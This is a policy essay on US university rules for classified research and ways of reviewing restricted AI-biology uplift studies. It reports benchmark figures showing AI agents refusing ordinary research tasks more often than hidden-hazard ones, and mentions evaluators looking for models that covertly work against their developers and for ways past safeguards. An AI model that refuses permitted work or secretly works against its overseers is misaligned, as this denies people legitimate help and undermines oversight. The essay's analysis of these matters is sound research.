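If the Pentagon paid for a larger share of American biology, its officials would start sending classification notices to universities that are not set up to receive them. Each university would then apply its own rules, which differ a good deal in wording, but hardly any of these rules would let a classified study of AI and biological risk stay on campus.

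### Four kinds of rule

Some universities refuse classified research outright. The University of Oregon's rule, adopted in May 1967, bars anyone from using university resources for it. The university also turns down grant applications if there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the government will later classify any part of the work. Stanford University's *Openness in Research*, a resolution its academic senate passed during protests in spring 1969 and later amended, is broader. It covers any programme in which an outside sponsor would probably delay publication for more than 90 days, and any programme so dependent on confidential data that a member without access to the data could not participate fully. Restrictions from a company could meet either condition as easily as restrictions from a government.

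Six of the 13 universities in the table below generally refuse classified research but let senior officials make exceptions. Iowa State University's *Restrictions on Reporting Research Results* (2009) allows exceptions only in "very rare cases", and the vice president for research, the provost and the president must all agree. Northeastern University's *Policy on Openness In Research* (2008) lets a single official decide but requires the research to be critically important to the university's mission. At George Washington University, the president decides. UW–Madison lets its vice chancellor for research accept a classified contract if the work furthers national security, suitable facilities exist, the sponsor pays all the extra security costs and the education of the students involved does not suffer.

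One condition in University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* (2010) is that the restricted results must be only a small part of the whole, unless the agency lets the researchers publish an unclassified report after reviewing it. The main result of an uplift study is often its only sensitive part, in which case Louisville could accept the project only if the agency allowed such a report.

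Other universities keep secret work off campus but allow it elsewhere. Under the University of New Hampshire's *Classified Work*, researchers may join classified projects if they use and store the information off campus and obtain their own clearances.

Colorado State University looks the most permissive, since it follows the federal security manual for contractors and lets staff and students do classified research under five conditions. But one condition is that the work is "basically non-classified in nature" and becomes secret only incidentally, for example because someone has to read a classified document or visit a classified site. A study with a secret result would not meet that condition. One state university's rules in the *Ohio Administrative Code* give fuller permission. They provide for a classified research programme overseen by a committee, which must include at least one professor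 or dean with a security clearance.

Among the universities with the most work on AI and biosecurity, only Stanford fits neatly into one of these groups. MIT's written rule allows exceptions, but Chan and colleagues recommended no exceptions for research on campus and directed professors to Lincoln Laboratory. Johns Hopkins does its classified work at the Applied Physics Laboratory, away from its academic departments. In slides for its medical campus, Johns Hopkins University (2025) teaches staff to spot clauses that give a sponsor control over publication, including those that define the university's own results as confidential. Berkeley's position depends on the University of California's *Performance of Classified Research*, a chapter of the manual for its contract offices. The university has no system-wide ban and leaves the decision to each campus. The chapter lists only four units with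 a facility clearance, and Berkeley is not among them, though the university warns that much of the chapter is obsolete.

| Kind of rule | University | Who can allow secret work, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Oregon | Nobody; the university ends research that becomes classified |
| Refusal | Stanford | Nobody, though an investigator may consult restricted data that are peripheral to a project |
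| Rare exceptions | Iowa State | Three senior officials together |
| Rare exceptions | Northeastern | The senior vice provost for research |
| Rare exceptions | George Washington | The president, on the advice of two senior officials |
| Rare exceptions | Louisville | The executive vice president for research, after a dean's recommendation |
| Rare exceptions | Wisconsin | The vice chancellor for research; off campus until the university has secure rooms |
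| Rare exceptions | MIT | The provost, who approved none from 1975 to 2002; Lincoln Laboratory takes secret work |
| Off campus only | New Hampshire | Researchers may take part elsewhere |
| Off campus only | New Mexico | Researchers may take part at a government agency's facility |
| Permission under federal rules | Colorado State | Three levels of approval, for work that is secret only incidentally |
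| Each campus decides | Berkeley | The chancellor, but the campus would first need a facility clearance |
| Separate laboratory | Johns Hopkins | The Applied Physics Laboratory |

### New Mexico's new rule

The newest rule in the table replaced one of the oldest, which the University of New Mexico's faculty approved in March 1973. The old text, preserved in the university's *E10 revision log* (2022), let a professor go ahead with a classified contract even if the sponsor refused open publication. The professor could not set up restricted areas on campus, and students could not use secret data for degrees. Like any other sponsored project, classified research was supposed to help professors develop professionally and give students opportunities.

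The University of New Mexico's *Proposed changes to E10* (2026) cites the need to comply with federal laws and regulations as the reason for rewriting the policy after 53 years. In January 2026, the faculty committee that worked on the draft discussed it with the official who manages the university's secure work. According to the university's *Faculty Senate Policy Committee Meeting Notes* (2026), she thought it mattered most that nobody does classified research in a university building and that everyone who does it elsewhere has a clearance. The committee also heard that the university was "highly unlikely" ever to have its own secure facility because of the cost of building and running one.

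The University of New Mexico's new rule took effect on 26 May 2026. It begins "Classified research is never conducted on UNM Property" and allows the work only at a facility of the contracting agency. Nobody may use classified data in publications, conference talks, courses or theses. The university still recognizes that professors may choose classified research as a matter of academic freedom. It dropped the requirement to ask sponsors for unrestricted publication and the test of whether a project helps professors and students. Most of the additions concern security officers, inspections and discipline. The definition of classified information still cites a 1995 presidential order that Order 13526 replaced.

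The university nevertheless holds facility clearances from both the Pentagon and the Energy Department, so it can sponsor its professors' clearances and accept classified contracts, even though it has nowhere on campus to do the work. If a project became secret, a New Mexico biologist could therefore continue it in an agency's building, while a New Hampshire biologist would first have to find a clearance sponsor other than the university.

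### A study that becomes secret midway

Suppose a Pentagon agency gives a university an unclassified contract for an uplift study. The university bans classified work on campus, as New Hampshire does, but manages a cleared laboratory some miles away. The team has one professor, two postdocs and four doctoral students. The professor, one postdoc and one student are US citizens, and the other four are foreign nationals on temporary visas. An AI company has lent the team a model without its safeguards, and the team is comparing novices who use it with novices who have only a search engine. All the tasks are harmless. In the fourteenth month, early results show a large difference between the groups. The professor reports this to the agency, which decides that the comparison is Secret.

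According to the University of California, a Pentagon agency that classifies work under an existing agreement normally sends the campus a document called DD Form 254, which becomes part of the agreement once the university accepts it. The campus can instead terminate the agreement, but the result would remain classified, and the government can punish contractors who disclose classified information.

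Some universities have tried to prevent this situation through their contract rules. According to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Academic and Research Institutions*, a Minnesota regents' rule, last amended in 1971, barred accepting money under terms that "specifically" permitted retroactive classification. Such a rule would have kept the hypothetical team out of a contract with that clause, but it would have protected them less if an agency had claimed the results as its own under the classification order.

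When a project's security terms change, New Hampshire first tries to have the change withdrawn, then tries to negotiate continued work on whatever the change does not affect, and, failing that, ends the project in whole or in part. Oregon skips the negotiation and ends the research within a reasonable time, although it may still ask the government to lift the classification. American University's *AU Classified Research Policy* also allows such a request. In the invented case, the agency will not reverse its decision but agrees that the task design and scoring method are unclassified, so the team can continue with those.

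If the professor wants to keep the secret part on campus, the university needs a facility clearance there, and clearing a single laboratory is not enough. At the University of California, the president's office must hold a clearance before any campus can do classified work for the Pentagon. Regents, the president and other senior officers must also hold personal clearances unless the Pentagon excludes them, and a failure to process one of them could disqualify the whole university. The university must then maintain its clearance. The University of New Mexico's job advertisement *Industrial Security Officer* lists duties that include training cleared staff, keeping an inventory of classified documents, inspecting the university's own security arrangements and investigating violations. No university would do all this in time for a study of a model that its developer will soon replace.

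In this example, two of the four theses are about designing and scoring the tasks, and those students can carry on. The other two depend on the comparison between the groups. Those students have lost their main results after more than a year, because the university will not accept a thesis that the public cannot read. Iowa State advises against putting graduate students on projects that may restrict their right to publish. Following that advice would have prevented this loss, but it would also have kept the two students out of the study. Wisconsin's rule covers restrictions that arise at any point during a thesis project, and only the provost can grant an exception.

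The data are harder to divide into classified and unclassified parts. The agency could leave each novice's record unclassified, but anyone with all the records could recalculate the comparison in an afternoon, so the agency would probably want to classify those too. Copies are on the team's laptops and in their email, and the university has no place approved for storing classified data. All seven researchers already know the result, and the agency cannot change that. The borrowed model goes back to the company, which can choose whether to lend it to whoever takes over the study.

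The professor now has four options for the secret part.

| Option | Who can continue the secret study | What happens to the rest of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | None of the seven | All seven can work on the open parts or start something else |
| Hand it over to a cleared institute | None as university staff; the professor might advise as a paid consultant | The same as above |
| Move it to the affiliated laboratory | The professor and one postdoc; the citizen student could work there, but not towards a degree | Four lose the study because of their nationality |
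| Leave the university for a cleared employer | At most three, if the student gives up the degree or finishes it first | Four remain, without their supervisor |

These are upper limits, because anyone who continues needs a security clearance first. Handing over the study would also not guarantee the professor a continuing role. George Washington and the University of California both let professors consult on classified work, but neither normally sponsors a clearance for it, so the institute or the agency would have to be willing to arrange one. Any of the seven could instead join a nonprofit that runs privately funded trials, which the current classification order probably does not cover, and begin a new study without the classified data.

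### What classification takes away and what the ban adds

Classification alone excludes the four foreign members of the hypothetical team. Even if the university had no ban and had a secure building on campus, only the professor, one postdoc and one student could continue. The ban stops those three from doing the work on campus. If the university has no secure building, lifting the ban would not immediately let them work there. Wisconsin already allows exceptions to its ban, but it has no suitable rooms or cleared administrators, so it sends classified work to sites such as a secure facility in its research park.

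The figure of four foreign researchers in seven is invented, and a group made up only of citizens would lose nobody this way. But when Michigan's Cooley laboratory did secret research in 1967, ten or eleven of its 80 staff were foreigners whom the government would not clear, and the share of such staff in most university laboratories is almost certainly higher now. An affiliated laboratory doesn't help foreign researchers. MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* says that research there is open only to US citizens and other authorised US persons, and that this can exclude students and postdocs. Northeastern and Wisconsin tell their staff not to single out foreign scholars for restriction. A ban has an advantage for the foreign postdoc, because the university ends the secret project for everybody and the group may stay together on open work.

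Classification, more than university policy, would also keep the work from being published. University rules decide whether the work counts toward a professor's career. At Stanford, committees may not consider work that the whole advisory board on appointments cannot examine. George Washington evaluates professors only on work whose methods and results are public. Wisconsin is more accommodating, and tells professors without tenure to ask their mentors how the university will judge classified work. It also requires the head of a classified project to warn academic staff that they may be unable to publish.

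New Mexico asked the whole campus to comment on its new rule and received one comment, a question about how professors could document classified research when they came up for promotion. Middlebrook (2026), in *Request Faculty Senate Approval of Proposed Revision to Faculty Handbook Policies E10*, told the faculty senate's leaders that another committee would consider the question. All of this evidence is about rules, so it does not show how many professors have missed a promotion because of secret work. A senior professor with tenure could also bear that loss much more easily than the hypothetical postdoc.

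Scientists outside the team could not examine the study the way others have examined the Active Site trial. A second team that repeated the experiment would not know whether it had reached the same answer. A university ban has no effect on either problem.

University rules noticeably worsen only the effect on training. Suppose the agency's decision becomes widely known, and the following year a student at another university proposes an uplift study for a thesis. Stanford tells students not to begin a thesis if there is "any substantial possibility" that it will end up secret. Oregon would have to refuse to submit the grant application if it found that the government was now reasonably likely to classify the work. The university would then have discouraged a study that officials might never classify. A few classification decisions could close a subject to students on many campuses, including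 students whose results would have been harmless.

Students who get permission for secret work may be worse off for it. At Colorado State, students employed on a classified contract give up the tuition scholarships that graduate assistants normally receive, and they cannot use secret results in a thesis until they can share the data and analysis freely. Louisville keeps postdocs out of classified or sensitive research if the restrictions would limit their academic progress. George Washington lets students take part in secret research as private individuals if they get a clearance through another organisation and do the work elsewhere, but few doctoral students could do that and finish a degree on time.

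Academics would also lose access to data and models, though bans are only part of the reason. Campus rules against storing classified documents prevent a team from keeping a government threat assessment in its office. Stanford's rule can also apply to information that no government has classified. For example, a company might lend a model without safeguards on the condition that only one named researcher uses it. The project would break the rule if that condition kept the rest of the group from participating fully in the research. The company could avoid the problem by approving the whole group under its own agreement or by taking its model to a nonprofit, as the developers of the models in the largest trials have mostly done.

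Nonprofits and companies host most of the published uplift studies, so campus bans would directly cause only a small loss in numbers. That loss would fall on the people with the least choice about where they work, mainly students and junior researchers on visas. Other teams would also lose some future staff.

### The case for affiliated laboratories

Supporters of secret work at universities can point out that universities already do a great deal of it. According to the Wikipedia article *Applied Physics Laboratory*, the Johns Hopkins laboratory has more than 8,800 staff and a budget of $2.09 billion, and does both classified and unclassified research. In a critical opinion article in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025), a student group put the university's research spending at $3.8 billion, more than half of it at the laboratory. The Pentagon had just awarded the laboratory a ten-year missile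 defence contract worth up to $3 billion. The laboratory and the Hopkins medical school are both part of the university, so a classified AI-bio study could in principle move from one to the other without leaving it.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than a thousandth of the Applied Physics Laboratory's yearly budget, so cost would hardly matter to a laboratory of that size. A university without secure rooms would have to set them up first, which would make cost a major concern. Colorado State, Louisville and Wisconsin all expect sponsors to pay for the extra security, which suits a large weapons contract better than a small study of novices. Sponsors would usually save money by taking the study to a laboratory that already has secure rooms.

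The delay would depend on who does the work. The affiliated laboratory's staff already hold clearances and could start soon, but the professor and the postdoc might wait many months for theirs. The agency would then have to choose between a quick transfer and keeping the people who knew the research, as the Pentagon did when Penn gave up Spicerack. It would probably choose the quick transfer, because waiting would leave the model out of date.

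Independence is the hardest test for an affiliated laboratory, and whether it passes depends on whose claims it is checking. It has no stake in whether an AI company's model is safe, unless the company is also a partner or client. It could probably examine a developer's claims about biological risk better than most outsiders, because it could use intelligence about real attackers. But it would be badly placed to check the government's claims. The Navy sponsors the Applied Physics Laboratory. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Initial New Hire Onboarding Security Guidance* (2019) told new staff that sponsors regularly assess its security and that good ratings are critical to keeping its Top Secret clearance. Those assessments cover how the laboratory handles secrets, not its scientific conclusions, but a laboratory that depends on its government sponsors for money and access has reason to avoid quarrels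 with them. When a professor accused Lincoln's scientists of misconduct, the Pentagon kept MIT's investigators from the documents for years.

A university could go further and relax its ban, as some rules already allow in an emergency. At Colorado State, students may use classified results for their degrees if the governing board declares a national crisis. In the invented case, a university that lifted its ban and built a secure facility would let three people continue on campus instead of none. It would also take on the practical burdens that led MIT's committee to keep secret research away from campus.

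The best argument for relaxing a ban is that a university hosting a classified AI-bio project can at least ask what the project is for and end it. Universities lost that power over secret laboratories when they gave them up after 1967. But in the 1960s, that power did little to establish whether secret findings were right. A faculty committee with security clearances might check findings better if the agency guaranteed it access, and it could work at an affiliated laboratory without any change to campus rules.

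Most universities have no affiliated laboratory, and those that do cannot always use the nearest one. Berkeley Lab, the national laboratory beside the Berkeley campus, sets its data rules for unclassified research, so it would be poorly suited to a Secret study. The University of California's manual lists Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory farther away, among the units with a clearance. A Berkeley professor might be able to work there, but the foreign members of the professor's research group could not join them.

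### The Pentagon's audits of 2026

Universities have to weigh these choices while the Pentagon is examining whom their researchers work with. On 17 August 2026 it ordered 30 academic institutions to review their ties with certain foreign organisations and report within two weeks. Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026) reported that those failing to comply risked losing eligibility for federal research money. The order covered a Pentagon list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, kept under a 2018 defence law, and groups connected with the successors of the Confucius Institutes, China's state-backed language and culture programmes. The universities also had to assess whether they had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research.

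The Pentagon did not publish the names of the 30 institutions, but a US official gave them to a trade news site. The list in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions* includes MIT, Berkeley, Johns Hopkins and Harvard, but not Stanford, so most of the leading academic centres for AI and biosecurity discussed here were under review.

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In CBS News' *Pentagon orders "research security audit" at University of Illinois, 29 other schools* (2026), she said the council had helped develop the first version of the list, and most of the council's members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. She worried that the Pentagon would hold universities responsible for partnerships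 that predated the list.

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it was concerned about. The audits had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some were precautionary and ended ties with organisations not on the list, according to Marine Corps Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). The Pentagon praised seven universities for going "above and beyond". In its statement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, it warned that taxpayers' money would not support institutions whose partnerships put the country's technological advantage at risk.

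None of this classified any research, and a ban on classified work gave a university no protection against it. Congress had already restricted some open research through funding. According to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026), the Pentagon may not fund a university to do fundamental research in collaboration with an institution on the list, or with anyone that institution employs, unless an official grants a waiver. This is much narrower than classification because it restricts partners and leaves the results free to publish. But in the invented case, a foreign postdoc still on the payroll of a listed Chinese university could have put the contract at risk in its first month, long before the agency saw any results.

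The audits also show how universities respond when more than one contract is at stake. A university that rejects a classified project loses only that project, and many have accepted that loss for decades. In August the audited universities faced the possible loss of all future federal research funding, and within about two months all 30 had satisfied the Pentagon. Compliance may have been fairly easy, since according to Spreitzer most universities had already given up such partnerships. Accepting secret research on campus would be a much greater change, and nobody has threatened a university's wider funding to obtain it. If an agency ever did, a university would risk far more money by keeping its ban, and it might make an exception for a classified AI-bio study.

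## Ways to keep academic reviewers involved when details are restricted

An agency or company worried about one dangerous detail can restrict that detail without classifying the whole study. In 2025 and 2026, developers, nonprofits and academics proposed or tried several ways of doing this that would still let some outsiders check the claims. Most involve no classified information, so a university's ban would not keep its professors out, although its other rules might. How much a professor could learn depends on who picks the reviewers, whether they see the raw evidence, whether they can publish a disagreement and whether foreign researchers may take part. The disputes over missile defence were about the choice of reviewers, their access and their freedom to publish. A rule against foreign researchers would exclude many university scientists.

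### Graded reporting

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association that helped fund the Active Site trial, divided the information from AI-bio tests into three tiers in its 2025 *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Testers would publish the first tier and share the second within "trusted networks" of government agencies, researchers, other developers and vendors. The third would go only to people who need it to make decisions, such as the model's developer.

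A university team that followed these guidelines in reporting an uplift study would publish the research question, the participants' backgrounds, the models, a harmless sample task, the success rates of the two groups and the study's limitations. Trusted colleagues would also receive the detailed protocol, a full account of the attack that the harmless tasks represent, and the methods the team used to get the best performance from the models. If the team found a way past a safeguard, it would tell only the developer and perhaps a national security agency. It could tell more people once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months.

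This is stricter than Active Site's practice, since the Forum would keep the in-depth methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or private.

The tier can also depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. The Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to be able to test that claim. An academic could therefore check a reassuring claim more easily than an alarming one. That makes sense as a precaution against misuse, but alarming claims can also be wrong, and a company may have commercial reasons to make them. Gregory Koblentz could not assess Anthropic's five biology cases because the company had left out facts he needed.

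A university that bans classified research could publish under this scheme and could probably join a trusted network. But the Forum does not mention nationality, say who decides which researchers are trusted, or explain how someone left out could object. A professor inside the network could read the protocol and the detailed analysis, but would have no right under the guidelines to see participants' individual records or to publish criticism that draws on restricted material.

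### Tests with a public sample

Some benchmark writers publish a few tasks and restrict the rest. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological requests and accept legitimate ones. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks, adapting 61 from published research and inventing 46 that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard in an attached file. The team has released one task of each kind and restricts access to the full set.

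The team ran 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the ordinary tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused ordinary research tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which blocked the request before the model could reason about it.

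The two published tasks show what the team meant by a hidden hazard, and the paper explains the grading, but readers cannot tell whether the other 45 hazards were fair tests. The experts deliberately avoided obvious warning words, so a filter that reacts to words would miss many of the hazards. Someone with the whole set could judge how much of the gap came from weak safeguards and how much from the experts' choice of tasks. Wintermute and colleagues do not say who may have the full set or how to apply for it.

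Publishing even a few sample questions can help outside reviewers. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded benchmarks were the only biological tests whose reported results outsiders could clearly interpret, usually because they could examine example questions. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The developers could make their other tests easier to interpret by publishing a harmless example and the scoring range for each.

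*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test from SecureBio, with 542 prompts by 15 specialists. AI developers can use it before releasing a model, and a public tracker shows how often leading models refuse the dangerous prompts and answer the harmless ones. One of the nine authors also works at the Federal University of ABC in Brazil. An academic abroad can therefore help build a restricted test if nobody needs a security clearance, but this would be very unlikely if an American agency had classified the questions.

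### Managed access to data and models

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version of the plan, endorsed by more than 100 researchers, to restrict a small part of the data on dangerous viruses. Several of its contributors work at universities, including Fordham, Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford. The paper proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much a set of data might help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Controls would increase with each level after that: logging who uses the data at level 1, confirming users' identities at level 2, approving each use at level 3 and screening users in advance at level 4.

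Researchers would work with data at the top two levels in a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and staff would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England already handles health records this way, letting researchers analyse them without taking copies.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply only to newly created data but would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. A project's lead scientist would choose the data level before collecting anything, and a committee would review the choice by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want these protections because NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have complained that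 some of those decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research, and they have found the decisions difficult or impossible to appeal.

The proposal covers data that could train dangerous models, not findings about risk, but a trusted research environment would suit an uplift study well. The participants' records could stay on the secure system while a professor at another university recalculated the difference between the groups and checked whether the team had left anyone out. This would catch many statistical mistakes, though it would not show whether participants had secretly used a chatbot at home.

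The most important weakness is the check on results, because staff of the organisation that ran the study might have to approve the release of the professor's figure even if it contradicted the official one. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a right of appeal that covers decisions about data levels and access, so a scheme for uplift studies would need to extend it to blocked results.

Universities that ban classified research could take part, although Stanford's openness rule might exclude a project that depended heavily on the restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose no nationality test and want other countries to adopt similar rules. One safeguard they suggest would flag anyone who accessed the data from an unexpected country, which could inconvenience foreign collaborators.

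Managed access can also apply to the models. Marshall and colleagues suggest having models refuse the most dangerous questions from the general public but answer a wider range for verified scientists. Biosecurity researchers who passed further vetting could ask the most dangerous questions, to find out what a model could still do after its developer added safeguards. This would help academics whose tests fail because the model refuses to answer, as happened with some models on ABC-Bench.

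### Deciding what to withhold

All these schemes require someone to decide which details are dangerous. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, published a procedure for this in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Researchers there wrote it for the centre's own projects and hope other institutions will adapt it.

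The head of a project fills in a short form with the proposal, which usually takes less than half an hour. If the project goes ahead, a longer form follows within eight weeks or by the midpoint, whichever comes first. The team repeats both at the end, before publication. The team scores the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid combines the two scores into a risk group. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 would fall in the intermediate group. The recommendation would be to continue the research and publish the results without the methods and sensitive data.

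That recommendation suits a study whose danger lies in its technique, but not an uplift study, where the sensitive part is usually the result and other scientists need the methods to judge that result. The centre's researchers warn that the grid is unreliable for rare disasters, since it can give the same score to a one in 10,000 chance and a one in 100 chance. Many arguments about AI and biological weapons concern risks of this kind.

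For difficult cases, the centre's leaders can call on a review board of RAND staff and outside experts, who could include professors. The board works mainly from the completed forms, so its members might not see the underlying data. It advises the leaders, who make the decision. Readers might never learn that a member had disagreed, whereas the split vote on Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper became public. A university could still use the procedure without changing any rule on classified research, and it would give a professor a more definite basis than instinct for answering a worried official.

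An expert the researchers consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with people who need it. Researchers who want to keep a finding within a small group should therefore agree on the terms before sending it to an agency.

### Cleared panels drawn from universities

If an agency classified a finding, only people with clearances could check it, and some of them could be professors. A professional society could choose the review panel, as the American Physical Society did for its study of laser weapons. The agency could promise in writing to show the panel the data and let it publish an unclassified report. Most bans on classified research would allow this because the panel would read the documents off campus, at an agency or a cleared laboratory.

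A panel with security clearances could find out more about a secret study than any of the reviewers described so far. It could examine individual records, question the staff and compare the tasks with intelligence about real attackers. But the agency would review the panel's report before publication, and foreign professors could rarely join. Because clearances take a long time, the agency would need to clear a standing group in advance, along with some outside experts who could look for the panel's mistakes.

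### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. So far neither programme gives universities a formal role, and only Anthropic's is known to include biology.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says the company cannot publish all its evidence because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of the nonprofit METR received company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design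 of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

The biology reviewers have much weaker terms than METR. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio at the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Its reviewers have the most relevant expertise, but evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish, even when they disagree with the company. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

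A university might be unable to accept SecureBio's terms. MIT's sponsor rules, for example, would exclude a research contract that let the company approve publication, and might also exclude METR's terms because of the redactions. A professor might be able to take part as a private consultant, but could not bring in students as part of a research project. Neither arrangement requires a security clearance, so foreign researchers could take part if the company agreed.

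OpenAI announced its first group of evaluators on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, none of which is a university, and lists their subjects as the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, Goodfire will study models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these tasks is about biological risk, although a general test of safeguards could reveal a weakness that affects it.

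Critics doubted that OpenAI had given evaluators the access Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company often approves research team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's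 promise.

Both companies also signed the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic describes its pledge as working with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI presents its four evaluators as part of how it is meeting its own pledge. Under these descriptions, a company can choose its own evaluators, their work may but need not cover biology, and universities have no particular role. The accord could help academics if a company chose a university group for the biological part of an audit, but neither company has announced such a choice.

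### What an evaluator can find

METR had already shown that an invited evaluator can publish findings that are awkward for its host. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, while the company's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, reported that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. They also reported that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown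 Calls* (2026).

An evaluator can reduce this problem by telling readers which conclusions they have to take on trust. When METR examined part of an earlier Anthropic report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every conclusion that relied on this private evidence. A biology reviewer could do the same without disclosing anything dangerous.

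People with no special access can also find weaknesses if a company publishes enough ordinary detail. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, examined Anthropic's claim that its Mythos 5.1 model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The review agreed with Anthropic on the public evidence. But it used the time limits, computing allowance and prices Anthropic had published to work out that the human experts in one test had received perhaps two to ten times the model's resources, so the test might have understated what the model could do. It also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence before release, although the company had arranged outside reviews of other risks.

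The question a company asks its reviewers matters as much as the access it gives them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had changed its threshold for new weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous people to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. If Anthropic asked reviewers only whether a model had crossed that threshold, they could correctly answer no without discussing whether the company should have moved it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web published its article.

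### The arrangements compared

The table applies the four questions to each arrangement. The entries for cleared panels describe how one would probably work under current American rules.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewers | Raw evidence | Publishing a disagreement | Foreign researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's reporting tiers | Unclear for the trusted networks | Detailed analysis for trusted people; no right to individual records | Free for readers of the public part; no rule for the rest | No nationality rule |
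| BioSecBench-Refusal | Those who hold the test, on terms they have not published | Two tasks for everyone, all 107 for those admitted | No published rule | No published rule |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Data providers, under an independent board's rules | Yes, on a secure system | After a check on what leaves the system | No nationality test |
| RAND's procedure | The centre's leaders | Mainly the completed forms | Advice goes to the leaders, who decide | No clearance needed |
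| Cleared university panel | The agency, or a society it accepts | Yes, if the agency keeps its promise | After a security review | Rarely |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Most internal evidence | Yes, with redactions that METR can question | No clearance needed |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Narrow, for one chapter | Only with approval | No clearance needed |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | OpenAI | Selected models, data and documents | Terms differ between the four | No clearance needed, but OpenAI approves many team members |

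In every arrangement already running inside a company, the company chooses who reviews its claims. Only the Biosecurity Data Levels proposal includes an independent board, which Congress has not created. METR has the best combination of access and freedom to publish, but its work at Anthropic has mostly concerned how fast AI is improving and whether models behave as intended.

### Leaks and weak reviews

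People who favour classification may object that each additional reader is another possible leak. METR, for example, is an attractive target because AI companies trust it with their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A small university laboratory would probably find such attacks harder to detect. Technical controls help only partly. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues admit that the hidden markers they would use to trace leaked data are still hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

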